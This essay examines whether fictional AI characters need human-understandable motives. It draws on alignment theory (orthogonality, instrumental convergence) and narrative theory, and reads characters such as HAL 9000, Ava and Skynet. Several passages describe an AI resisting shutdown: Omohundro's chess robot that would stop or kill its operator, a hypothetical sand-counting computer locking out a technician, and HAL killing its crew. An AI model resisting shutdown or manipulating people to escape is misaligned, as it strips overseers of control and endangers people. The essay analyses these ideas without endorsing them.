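# Why AI characters in fiction have motives humans can understand

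## The argument and its four claims

Artificial minds appeared in stories long before computers existed. In the *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has attendants made of gold who think, speak and serve him. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" in a story about manufactured workers who destroy their masters. The Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* traces such characters through to the *Terminator* films and the television series *Westworld*. These machines differ a good deal in body and power, but their motives are mostly familiar: they want to live, to be free, to please someone or to take revenge.

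Literary scholars, novelists and writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) have criticized fiction for giving AI characters familiar motives. The strongest version of their argument is as follows. Audiences stay with a story because a character wants something they can understand, so writers give AI characters human motives. After a century of this, fiction contains a great many machines that rebel like slaves or long for acceptance, and hardly any that pursue something no person would care about. Most people have no other detailed picture of a very capable AI, so they apply this one to the real technology. This misleads them, because the ability to reason well doesn't bring human fears and affections with it.

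Mason, a novelist and computer scientist, gives a compact version of the argument in *What Fiction Gets Wrong About AI*. He sorts AI stories into Frankenstein, where the machine goes rogue, and Pinocchio, where it wants to be a real boy. He sees no reason why a real AI would care about what matters to humans, and guesses that it would rather spend a few billion years on number theory. He compares this to living near a crow in his backyard without ever wanting to build nests himself.

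### Where the argument can break

The complaint contains four separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The claim about storytelling is that narrative needs characters with human-legible motives, meaning goals or reasons for acting that an audience can recognise and follow from its own experience. The Royal Society report comes close to this claim, saying that storytelling "tends to privilege human actors enacting human dramas". It adds that viewers identify easily with the robots of *Westworld* because human actors play them. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, the anthropologist Beth Singler makes the narrower point that an AI in a story has to be able to communicate with the other characters. Neither remark shows that narrative needs human-legible motives, because the Royal Society report describes only a tendency, and a character can talk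 fluently about a goal that nobody else shares.

The claim about frequency is that fiction therefore rarely shows AI with alien goals. An alien goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, that no human holds, and that no human need or feeling explains. This claim could be false even if the claim about storytelling is true, because the character whose motives readers understand need not be the AI. Mason compares the AIs in his own novel, *Void Star*, to the planet-like being in Stanisław Lem's *Solaris*, which generations of scientists fail to understand. Readers can still relate to the scientists' curiosity and wasted careers. If enough writers told stories this way, AI with alien goals would be common in fiction, even though the stories would still depend on human desires.

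Even if alien goals are rare in fiction, the claim that such fiction shapes what people expect of real AI could still be false, because people have other sources for their beliefs. The Royal Society lists personal experience of existing applications alongside narratives, and the TechRadar article treats fiction as one factor among several. People also don't need films to learn anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts and motives to things that are not human. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of someone who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate. The Royal Society does assert that narratives affect public confidence and policy, but its report summarises what experts said at four workshops, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of audiences.

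The claim about error is that the expectations are wrong, because real AI would not have human-like motives. Fiction could strongly shape people's expectations and still shape them well. Critics also disagree about what the mistake is. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) criticizes humanoid characters because much actual AI is distributed and embedded in larger systems, such as those that help doctors detect breast cancer. On this view, people picture the wrong kind of machine and should think about present-day software instead. Alignment writers believe people are wrong about what a very capable machine would want, and should worry about something stranger than a robot uprising. Both groups can say that fiction misleads the public while holding nearly opposite views of how much danger there is.

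### Human goals, clear goals, feelings and sympathy

The word "human-like" is also ambiguous. It can mean that humans have the same goal as the character, that an audience can understand the goal, that the character shows emotion, or that the audience sympathises with the character. A character can easily have some of these properties without the others.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes it as a superintelligence (an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into factories. According to the reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips were chosen because they have no emotional weight, unlike goals such as curing cancer or winning wars.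 The maximiser would make an awkward lead for a film, but not because its goal is hard to understand, since a small child could state it even though no human has it.

Other cases mix the properties differently. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, pursued a human aim without feeling. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the alignment writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes it as behaving as if it wanted to win but having no passion for chess. The same page discusses old pulp magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off beautiful women. The monsters have a human desire in a nonhuman body, and the covers don't encourage sympathy for them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the illustrators imagined themselves as the monster and assumed it would be attracted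 to the same women they were.

Yudkowsky has also compared AI run amok to a character that audiences follow easily, though it has no evident inner life. He told a conference that such an AI would look less like the Terminator than like the overeager broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life (Conn, 2016, *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*).

Friendly machines can be just as unlike people. Bostrom thought it quite plausible that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to liberate itself, though he noted that humans are rarely willing slaves. Audiences may warm to a contented robot butler and easily miss that its motives differ from a human's, because the difference is pleasant.

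### Why an alien goal can look familiar

The claim about error relies on two theses that Bostrom stated in 2012. Both depend on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to a final goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* gives the example of a runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goal is to buy new trainers.

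The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. In Bostrom's words, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he argues that this skill serves whatever end the agent has. A machine could be brilliant and care only about calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. A space alien would probably be less strange than that, since evolution would have given it some concern with food, injury and offspring.

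Bostrom cautions that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The larger limit is that the thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and it too concludes that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist. The claim about error also requires that the AI people actually build *will* lack human-like motives. Bostrom does say that simple goals like sand-counting would be easier to build than human-like values, but that is a separate engineering prediction. It is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing than it may have seemed in 2012.

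Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that certain goals are useful as means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, the agent can keep working toward it by continuing to exist. This gives the agent a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

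The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already made a similar argument about a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) warned that, without special precautions, the robot "will resist being turned off". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) spells out the steps. The robot ranks futures by how much good chess it wins in them. It can't win any chess once someone has unplugged it, so it acquires the subgoal of preventing that. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying, it acquires the subgoal of stopping him permanently, and because its utility function values only chess, nothing in it counts against murder. Omohundro writes that such a robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

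Omohundro starts from a goal with no malice in it, but he can best describe the resulting behaviour by comparing it to that of a type of human villain. Someone who knew AI only from films about Skynet, the murderous defence network of the *Terminator* series, might therefore predict the robot's behaviour fairly well but be quite wrong about its motive. So the claim about error could hold for motives and partly fail for behaviour. Bostrom is wary of Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble with everything else they want, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

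Some writers dispute the convergence thesis. Mason thinks an AI would want to rule the world about as much as a person wants to rule the hard drives in a distant server farm. But he grants that the hard drives might be useful or even necessary for the person's goals, which is most of what the thesis requires. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* gives a more developed objection, arguing that people project the goals of evolved creatures onto machines. A chess engine, for example, doesn't resist being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. The article also argues that designers can and should make an AI's goals conditional and time-bounded, so that the AI pursues them only while it is running and always subject to further instructions.

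The chess engine is weak evidence because, unlike Omohundro's imagined robot, an ordinary engine has no information about its power supply. The point about conditional goals is stronger, because convergence gives an agent reason to resist shutdown only if it has a persistent goal that shutdown would frustrate. Omohundro himself exempts an agent whose goal is to turn itself off in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The two sides disagree about whether developers can reliably install conditional goals. Omohundro worries that simple proposals tend to create complex incentives that lead back to the same behaviour.

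### One shutdown, four motives

In an example scene, a computer runs a marine research station on Boracay. When a technician arrives to shut it down for good, it locks the door as she reaches the power room.

A scene in which a computer fears death is easy to write. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer, HAL 9000, says "I'm afraid, Dave" as an astronaut removes its memory modules, and even viewers who have just watched it kill the crew may feel for it. Survival is HAL's final goal in this scene, and the writer has to add very little beyond a change in its voice.

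If the computer is resentful, the viewer looks for a past injury to explain it. Perhaps the staff worked the computer for years without thanks and are now discarding it. The viewer then sees the locked door as retaliation and starts judging whether the staff deserve it. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AI will be catastrophic, but it rejects a similar plot in which AIs turn on humanity because people worked them hard without pay. It argues that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural machinery that underlies vengefulness in people.

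Now suppose the station's founders asked the computer to watch over a dying reef until it recovers. The viewer sees the computer as a sentry who will not leave the post, and may be torn between siding with it and siding with the technician. Staying switched on is now a means of carrying out its mission. People gave it that mission, and viewers can imagine caring about it.

In the final case, the computer has Bostrom's goal of counting the island's sand. It feels no fear or resentment, but it locks the door because a shutdown would end the count. A viewer who sees only the locked door will probably assume fear or malice, because those explanations come to mind most easily. The writer therefore has to establish the goal beforehand, perhaps by showing drones sifting the beach and a wall display with a running total that nobody reads. The writer also has to show that the count depends on power,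 for example through an earlier blackout that erases a week's tally, after which the machine quietly lays a second cable.

The writer must also rule out the human explanations, and could do so by having the technician offer to move the count to another machine. That offer would not comfort a computer afraid of dying or settle a grudge, but the sand-counter might accept it and open the door. Bostrom argues that for software that can copy itself, the continuity of the goal matters more than the survival of a particular machine. The sand-counter might first want to inspect the replacement, since Omohundro expects systems to trust their own commitment to a goal more than a copy's. The reef's guardian might accept the same offer, but unlike the sand-counter, it would also stand down if the founders released it from its duty.

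This reasoning is easy to follow. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood the reasoning behind the chess robot and explained it to his friends. The viewer recognises the step from an end to a means, so the sand-counter has an instrumental goal that humans can understand, even though it serves an alien final goal. The scene still gives the viewer no reason to care whether the count continues, and the writer will probably have to supply one through the technician.

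## What narrative theory says about characters and desire

The sand-counting computer already has most of what writing teachers ask of a character. Kurt Vonnegut advised short-story writers to make every character want something, even if it is only a glass of water. Syd Field's screenwriting manual *Screenplay* (1979) tells writers to decide on the main character's "dramatic need", meaning what the character is trying to win or get during the film. Neither rule restricts what a character can want, so a complete count of the sand on a beach would qualify as well as something as human as a glass of water.

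Aristotle comes close to the same rule in the *Poetics*. He says that character shows what a person chooses, so a speech whose speaker neither chooses nor avoids anything doesn't express character. But he ranks character below plot, and he thinks a tragedy could do without character but not without action. He therefore supports the idea that something has to happen more strongly than the idea that someone has to want something.

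The linguist A. J. Greimas made desire part of a formal model in *Structural Semantics* (1966). He built on Vladimir Propp, who in 1928 had broken Russian folktales down into a fixed set of actions and the roles that perform them. Greimas reduced the roles to six, which he called actants. A subject pursues an object, and Greimas calls the relation between them desire. A sender starts the pursuit, a receiver stands to gain from it, and helpers and opponents make it easier or harder. An actant is a position in a story, so almost anything can fill it. In one of Greimas's examples, the subject is a philosopher, the object is the world, the sender is God and the opponent is matter.

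The sand-counter fits this model. The computer is the subject, the finished count is the object, the drones are helpers and the technician is the opponent. If the claim about storytelling meant only that a story needs a character who pursues something, Greimas would support it, but it would not rule out alien goals. His model describes pursuit from the outside, and a reader can identify who is pursuing what and still not care, as when reading the move list of a game between two chess engines.

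### Why the actors in novels are human

In *People*, a chapter of *Aspects of the Novel* (1927), E. M. Forster says that the actors in a story "are, or pretend to be, human beings". One reason he gives is that novelists are human and make up characters partly from guesses about themselves. Another is that they know too little about the psychology of other animals, so animals in books tend to be symbols or little men in disguise.

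Forster thought science might one day give novelists the knowledge they lacked. He imagined that literary wolves two hundred years on would differ from Kipling's as much as the African hero of *Batouala*, a 1921 novel, differs from Man Friday in *Robinson Crusoe*. The comparison is slightly awkward, because Africans had ordinary human motives all along and European novelists had not bothered to learn about them, whereas better knowledge of wolves or machines might show that they are stranger than anyone had assumed. Still, his explanation concerns what writers know, and it gives no reason to think readers couldn't follow a well-informed portrait of a non-human mind.

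Critics of fictional AI could make more use of Forster's comparison, in the same chapter, between *Homo sapiens* and "Homo Fictus", the species that lives in novels. He lists the main facts of human life as birth, food, sleep, love and death, and finds that novels get the proportions badly wrong. Characters eat together for company but are seldom hungry, and they hardly sleep. They are "tirelessly occupied with human relationships", though Forster doubts that real people spend more than about two hours a day on love, even when he defines it very broadly. He attributes love's prominence in novels to the novelist's heightened state while writing and to convenience, since a marriage ends a book as neatly as a death does.

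So people in novels don't have quite human motives either. A fictional robot that longs for someone to love it but never thinks about spare parts or electricity is more like Homo Fictus than like a real person.

### Reading a character's mind

Forster also thought that readers can know a character completely, as they can never know a friend. Scholars who borrow from cognitive psychology have since tried to explain how readers get to know characters. In *Theory of Mind and Experimental Representations of Fictional Consciousness*, Lisa Zunshine (2003) starts with a scene from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* in which Peter Walsh trembles as he pays an unexpected visit to Clarissa Dalloway, a woman from his past. Zunshine asks why readers don't suspect that he has Parkinson's disease.

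Zunshine argues that the reader sees Walsh trembling, drops the bodily explanations without noticing, settles on a state of mind and uses it to guess what he will do next. If he were ill, Woolf would have to say so, but she can leave his excitement for the reader to infer. Psychologists call the ability to infer states of mind from what people do theory of mind, or mind-reading. Zunshine argues that it evolved for dealing with real people and that fiction exploits it. She concludes that it "makes literature as we know it possible".

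Zunshine adds a classroom story from the critic Stanley Fish. One of his students was waving a hand, and the others said he obviously wanted to speak. Fish pointed out that someone who knew nothing about classrooms might have guessed that the student was pointing at the lights or warning that the sky was falling. Zunshine noticed that even Fish's wrong guesses gave the student a purpose, and none explained the waving as something done to him, such as a person behind him jerking his sleeve with a string.

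This helps to explain why a locked door on Boracay looks like fear or malice. But "it locked the door because it wanted to finish the count" also appeals to a state of mind. It has the same form as one of Zunshine's examples, in which Lucy reaches for the chocolate because she wants something sweet. Readers need a desire they can attribute to the character, but the account doesn't require them to share it. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute desires even to triangles moving in a short film. Human experience supplies the reader's default guess about a character's motive. A writer can override that guess, just as Woolf could have given Walsh an illness, but it takes extra words.

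Some of Zunshine's evidence is less convincing today. She relies on autism research from around the 1990s, including the claim that autistic people take little interest in stories, and she cites Temple Grandin's bewilderment at *Romeo and Juliet*. Many autistic people read and write novels, and Zunshine herself admits that the link between autism and interest in stories was still unclear. Her point about Walsh's trembling doesn't depend on this evidence.

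Alan Palmer's *Fictional Minds* (2004) argues more broadly that narrative is fundamentally a description of how characters' minds work. Earlier critics had concentrated on thoughts that a novelist puts into words. Palmer wanted to include everything else that minds do, much of which readers infer from behaviour. Maria Mäkelä (2013), in *Cycles of Narrative Necessity*, compares this picture of reading to a cocktail party where all the guests are trying to figure one another out. Palmer acknowledges that authors differ greatly, and has remarked that Henry Fielding shows much less of his characters' minds than James Joyce does and relies more on events.

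Mäkelä doubts that readers treat characters the way they treat people at parties. Her test case is "Privacy", a short story by Richard Ford in which a married man confesses to watching a woman undress in a window opposite while his wife sleeps nearby. He says he doesn't know all that he thought at the time, but then he vividly describes the cold and the secrecy, and hints at later failures he never explains. The confession, Mäkelä says, sounds like something one might hear in a pub, yet the reader can't tell whether he is remembering his feelings or making them up as he talks. She thinks readers typically move back and forth like this between recognition and estrangement when they engage with fictional minds. If she is right, readers already accept a good deal of obscurity in the motives of ordinary human characters, so accepting a machine with an odd goal is less of a leap than it seems.

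### Stories and human experience

Among narrative theorists, Monika Fludernik comes closest to the claim about storytelling, in *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology* (1996). The handbook entry *Experientiality* explains her reasoning. She starts with conversations in which people tell friends about something that happened to them. The teller was physically present, was trying to do something, felt time passing and had feelings about how it went. People retell such events because they were memorable, funny or frightening. Fludernik calls the evocation of this kind of experience "experientiality", and defines narrative by it rather than by plot. In her view, a story can lack a plot but cannot exist "without a human (anthropomorphic) experiencer of some sort at some narrative level".

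That sentence leaves room for alien minds, though it seems to ban them, because its last few words require only one experiencer somewhere in the story. This could be a narrator, a frightened witness, or one of the baffled scientists in *Solaris*. The other characters can be as strange as the author likes.

The ban is also partly a matter of definition. Fludernik holds that summaries and factual reports have little or no narrative quality because they leave out experience. If someone wrote forty pages about the sand-counter in which nobody feels anything, Fludernik could call the result a report, and by her definition she would be correct. But this only settles how to use the word "narrative", and readers might still enjoy the forty pages. In *Rethinking Narrativity*, Davis calls Fludernik's redefinition controversial and quotes the key sentence with "experience" where the handbook entry has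 "experiencer". Davis's wording makes the condition even looser, since the experience might not belong to a character.

Other critics object that the definition is too broad. Jan Alber's example is lyric poetry, which often depicts a mind without telling much of a story. *Experientiality* accepts this and concludes that human experience is necessary for narrative but not sufficient. It calls experience necessary because even the most bizarre stories speak to human concerns, but hardly any story could fail that test. A story about a machine that cares only for sand would pass if a reader worried about the technician.

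The same entry points out that Fludernik never made clear whether experientiality is in the text or happens in the reader. The narrative theorist Marco Caracciolo, who has written widely on non-human characters, argues that it arises from the interaction between a story and the reader's past experience. In *Towards a 'Natural' Narratology Twenty Years After*, Fludernik (2018) cautiously welcomed his extension of the term. If experience can come from the reader, the case for giving every important character a human-like mind is weaker still.

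### Characters without readable motives

In most stories people act, while animals and landscapes serve them as tools or scenery. Caracciolo treats this as a bias of narrative, a term that allows for exceptions. He considers Odradek, from Franz Kafka's very short story "The Cares of a Family Man". Odradek looks like a flat, star-shaped spool with bits of old thread on it. It can stand up and talk, it lurks on the stairs, and its laugh sounds like fallen leaves. The father who narrates the story wonders whether it can die. He reasons that everything that dies has worn itself out pursuing some aim, and Odradek has none.

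Vonnegut said every character should want something, even if it is only a glass of water. Odradek, the creature in Kafka's "The Cares of a Family Man," wants nothing, so by that rule it isn't a proper character. In Greimas's terms, it is a subject without an object. The story still works because any parent can understand the father's feelings. He suspects that Odradek will still be rolling about at the feet of his grandchildren, and he finds the idea that it might outlive him almost painful.

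In 2008 H. Porter Abbott wrote about characters whose minds readers cannot read. Readers tend to explain such a character away, for example as a madman or a symbol, and Abbott thinks they sometimes do better to accept that they don't know. Herman Melville's "Bartleby, the Scrivener" is the classic case. Bartleby is a clerk who answers requests with "I would prefer not to", gives up work altogether and won't leave the office. *Doing Justice to Bartleby* notes that the only background the story gives about him is a rumour that he once worked in the Dead Letter Office in Washington, which the lawyer who narrates can't confirm. The lawyer himself is easy to read. He is by turns irritated, sorry and ashamed, and he badly wants to know what is wrong with his clerk.

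Bartleby is human, so a human character's motive evidently isn't always understandable. *Moby-Dick* also has a character whose motive is unclear, the whale, but Captain Ahab's desire is strong enough to drive the story. Barnes remarks in *If I could talk to the animals* that the novel would be a different book if the whale spoke to him in good English.

However, an unreadable mind differs from an alien goal, since readers know what the sand-counter wants but not what Bartleby wants. A writer who wants a strange AI may find it easier to leave its motives unexplained than to invent an alien one. But the audience may then assume the first motive that comes to mind, which will usually be a human one if Zunshine is right. For example, viewers may conclude that a silent machine hated its makers.

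### When the non-human tells the story

Placing an understandable human beside the strange character won't help a writer whose machine is the narrator. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, says that relatively few science fiction authors have written non-human minds from the inside, though this is a judgement from reading, not a count. He attributes this to difficulty, citing Dorrit Cohn on how hard it is to project oneself into any other mind, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that humans can't know what it is like to be a bat. But Nagel's argument is about experience, not desire. Readers may never know what echolocation feels like, but they can easily understand that many bats want insects.

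The best-known account of such narrators is *The storied lives of non-human narrators* (2014), by Lars Bernaerts, Caracciolo, Luc Herman and Bart Vervaeck. It describes a "double dialectic of empathy and defamiliarization" (quoted in O'Key, *Animal Collectives*, 2020). Readers project human experience onto the animal or object that is speaking, but they also have to acknowledge that it isn't human, which can make their own assumptions about human life look odd.

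Yoko Tawada's novel *Memoirs of a Polar Bear*, which O'Key discusses at length, shows how a non-human narrator can be both familiar and strange. The grandmother bear, who is writing her memoirs, observes that the people who invented human rights were thinking only of human beings. Readers easily understand her complaint about exclusion, though "human rights" sounds peculiar for a moment because the speaker is a bear. This defamiliarization changes how readers see humans, but the bear's motive stays mostly familiar. So a non-human narrator doesn't necessarily have an alien goal, and a machine could narrate a whole novel while wanting something as ordinary as respect.

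Caracciolo's *Beyond Other Minds* (2014) argues, using a story by Julio Cortázar, that narration from inside a character can lead readers to share states of mind that are unusual or even impossible. He explains this with what the theorist Lubomír Doležel called authentication. In some stories nothing could contradict the narrator's statements about what a character thinks, so readers take them as true and imagine the state from the inside.

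This gives a novelist an advantage over a filmmaker. The scene on Boracay needed a series of staged clues to show what the computer wanted, while a novel can say in one sentence that the computer wanted the count finished and felt nothing about the switch. Readers will believe that sentence, but they may not care about the computer. The 200 readers in *Empathy for the inanimate* found stories with inanimate characters less emotionally engaging.

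### Necessity, preference and habit

Narrative does not require every important character to have a motive humans can understand, since people still read about Odradek and Bartleby, who lack one. The weaker requirement that remains is that some mind in or around the story must make sense to the reader. Even this rests partly on Fludernik's choice of definition, and Popova, a cognitive scientist, says that researchers have reached no consensus on what makes a good literary narrative or how readers understand one. None of these theories gives a reason why the mind that makes sense to the reader must be the AI's.

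A preference is harder to refute because it allows for counterexamples. Zunshine's default guess is a plausible source of such a preference. Another is the appeal of individual characters. Caracciolo, writing about animal groups in fiction, argues that when a story doesn't single out individuals, empathy becomes more abstract and readers respond to something like the moving pattern of a flock. A writer who wants to make readers cry will therefore usually pick one animal and give it a name.

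Some of this preference may be specific to the novel. O'Key knows of no full-length prose narrative in the voice of an animal collective, although billions of animals live in herds and swarms. Shorter works do have such narrators. Margaret Atwood wrote a poem in the voice of a mass of worms plotting against the human foot, and laboratory rats narrate Karen Joy Fowler's story "Us", though even they complain that breeding has removed their "individual personality". In Tawada's novel, the young bear Knut refers to himself in the third person until a sun bear laughs at him for it, after which he learns to say "I". O'Key connects the pattern to the work of Ian Watt, who linked the rise of the novel in eighteenth-century England to the market economy and to the philosophy of Locke and Descartes, with its emphasis on the individual perceiver. On that account, the single, self-aware "I" is a convention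 roughly three centuries old, and it suits software badly because a program can run in a thousand copies at once.

Writers also have practical reasons to give robots human motives, whether or not narrative in general requires them. Literary Hub's *Robots Are People Too* recommends non-human characters as a way of telling human stories. Its examples include the pigs and horses of *Animal Farm*, whose species help readers match them with figures from Soviet history. It also praises outsiders who can comment on human behaviour because they stand a little apart from it. Literary theory can't tell us whether publishers and studios also turn down stranger machines because they expect them to lose money.

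If readers only prefer a mind they can understand, rather than need one, a writer can still write about the sand-counter the way Kafka and Melville would. They used a worried father and an exasperated lawyer to give readers that mind, and left the other character as it was. But the story is then largely about the father or the lawyer. The Boracay story would be largely about the technician, and a reader might finish it knowing her very well and remembering the computer mainly for locking the door.

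## Well-known AI villains and friends, read for their motives

The astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* are bland, and most people remember the film for its computer, HAL 9000. Far Out Magazine's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL* quotes an interview in which Kubrick, the director, called HAL "the central character of this segment of the story." Other famous AI characters also have leading parts, and someone usually explains what they want eventually.

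The table compares ten of these characters. Eight are classics, and the other two are the security robot in the 2025 television series *Murderbot* and the Entity, the rogue program in the 2025 film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*. Murderbot first appeared in a 2017 novella by Martha Wells, and the Entity in the previous *Mission: Impossible* film, from 2023. Famous characters aren't a representative sample, so Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's survey of 300 works is a better guide to how common each type is.

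| Character | Final goal | Reason for harm or kindness | Emotion on show | Who explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, *2001* (1968) | Success of the mission, perhaps survival | Disputed | Fear | HAL; in the novel, the narrator |
| AM, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Revenge | Its makers gave it a mind and no freedom | Hatred | AM and one of its victims |
| Skynet, *Terminator* films (from 1984) | None beyond survival | People are a threat to it | None in the early films | A soldier and a Terminator |
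| Agent Smith, *The Matrix* (1999) | Escape from the simulation | Breaking a prisoner will let him leave | Disgust | Smith |
| Ava, *Ex Machina* (2014) | Escape into the world | Her maker plans to replace her | Hatred, and affection that may be fake | Ava and her maker |
| Data, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) | To become more human | Ethical programming and friendship | Almost none | Data |
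| Samantha, *Her* (2013) | To learn and grow | Love | Love, jealousy, delight | Samantha |
| The Minds, Culture novels (1987–2012) | Good lives for everyone | Concern for other sentient beings | Affection, amusement, grief | The Minds and the narrators |
| Murderbot, *Murderbot* (series, 2025) | To watch television in peace | Reluctant attachment to its clients | Embarrassment, anxiety | Murderbot, in voice-over |
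| The Entity, *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | None beyond survival | People could still destroy it | None | The agents hunting it |

A person could have any of the goals in the second column. Skynet and the Entity come closest to being exceptions, but only because the scriptwriters don't say what the machines want to survive for. Nobody in either story suggests that the machine wants to survive to pursue a strange goal.

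### Why HAL kills

The two astronauts who are awake begin to doubt HAL when it reports a fault they can't find. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips through the window and soon kills four of the five people aboard. Kubrick blamed something like wounded pride, saying in 1969 that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it couldn't accept evidence that it was fallible, according to The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*.

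Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, blamed HAL's orders to conceal things from the crew, which conflicted with its earlier programming. Mind Matters (2026) describes the result as something akin to guilt, with HAL killing one astronaut to cover up a lie. The reviewer isn't persuaded ("I don't see a toaster forming a conscience") and prefers a HAL that simply ranks one order above another.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approaches the killings as a court might, and would defend HAL by arguing that it acted in self-defence. In Clarke's novel, HAL expects disconnection to throw it into "an unimaginable state of unconsciousness". Dennett points out that the astronaut removes HAL's memory modules without smashing them, so someone could put them back. But if nobody ever taught HAL that a computer can wake up again, its ignorance might be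 an excuse. Dennett also considers the less selfish motive that HAL may have believed its disconnection would endanger the mission. In that case, it faced the same dilemma as a human who had devoted a life to that mission.

The sand-counter would accept an offer to move its task to another machine, and HAL hears of a roughly similar option in the film. During the conversation that HAL lip-reads, the astronauts also talk about continuing the voyage under the control of computers on Earth. If HAL cared only about the mission, it might at least have asked how that would work. Instead it tries to kill them, which looks more like fear or pride. But HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage and the two astronauts don't, so it could also have judged them unfit to carry on without it, and the plot doesn't settle which motive it had.

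The film also leaves open whether HAL feels anything. One of the astronauts tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions because its programmers wanted it to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. Dennett thinks the programming could give HAL either a stock of ready-made phrases or deeper states that shift its attention and priorities much as emotions do in people.

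On screen, HAL is mostly a red light that never changes. *Hal's Ready for His Close-up*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes a close-up of a character who realises that his crewmates are about to betray him, and only then mentions that the character is an inanimate object. The audience infers HAL's crisis, much as the readers in Zunshine's example infer Peter Walsh's excitement.

### Hatred, escape and disgust

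AM's motive, in Harlan Ellison's short story, is much more explicit. AM began as a computer for running a world war. It has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. One of them, the narrator, explains that AM's makers gave it a mind but no way to wander or belong anywhere. AM also describes its hatred at length. It resembles the resentful computer from Boracay, but on a planetary scale, and the story includes the past injury that an audience would look for.

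Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, has also been wronged, and she has a better plan. Her maker, Nathan, keeps her in a locked room and brings in a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. She asks Caleb what will happen to her if she fails, and persuades him that she likes him. She asks Nathan whether it is strange "to have made something that hates you". Nathan later reveals that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to get out, which makes her affection look like a means of escape. Once she is free, she helps to kill Nathan and leaves Caleb locked in the building. Her final goal is still modest and appealing. She had told Caleb that she would like to visit a busy traffic intersection and watch people, and in the last scene she is standing at one.

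In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) uses Agent Smith as his example of anthropomorphism. Smith is a program that polices the Matrix, a simulation in which machines keep humanity captive. Yudkowsky describes him as calm at first, with a passive face. Later, while interrogating the human rebel Morpheus, Smith vents his disgust with humanity, and his face shows the expression that people in every known culture use for disgust.

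Yudkowsky's objection rests on evolutionary reasoning. If a complicated trait needed ten genes, and half the population had each of them, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so selection could hardly favour the trait. Complicated traits can therefore evolve only by building on genes that nearly everyone already has, which is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions. Because these emotions are universal, people forget the elaborate machinery behind them and expect to find them in any mind, although a computer would have that machinery only if something put it there.

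Yudkowsky (2006) writes that an AI that has human emotions but represses them except under extreme stress "makes very little sense". According to the summary of his 2008 blog post in *[SEQ RERUN] Points of Departure*, he thought that Hollywood's "emotionless" AIs mostly behave like emotionally repressed humans.

In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith takes out his earpiece before he confesses to Morpheus, like an officer who wants to speak off the record. He says he can't stand the smell of the place. His disgust explains why he is in a hurry to get Morpheus's codes, which would help destroy the last human city and leave him no reason to stay.

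Smith's job is to pass among people, so his makers had a reason to give him an expressive human face. They had no obvious reason to make him feel disgust, and the film doesn't offer one. It does treat his outburst as abnormal, since the other agents are puzzled when they walk in and find that he has cut himself off from them.

### Does Skynet hate people?

Skynet is the usual example of a machine that hates people. Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a German survey in which 76 per cent of respondents knew the Terminator by name. When a podcast host asked the journalist Kelsey Piper in 2021 whether AI risk was like *Terminator 2*, she said it wasn't, and made fun of stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris had likewise dismissed the idea of AIs that become "spontaneously malicious".

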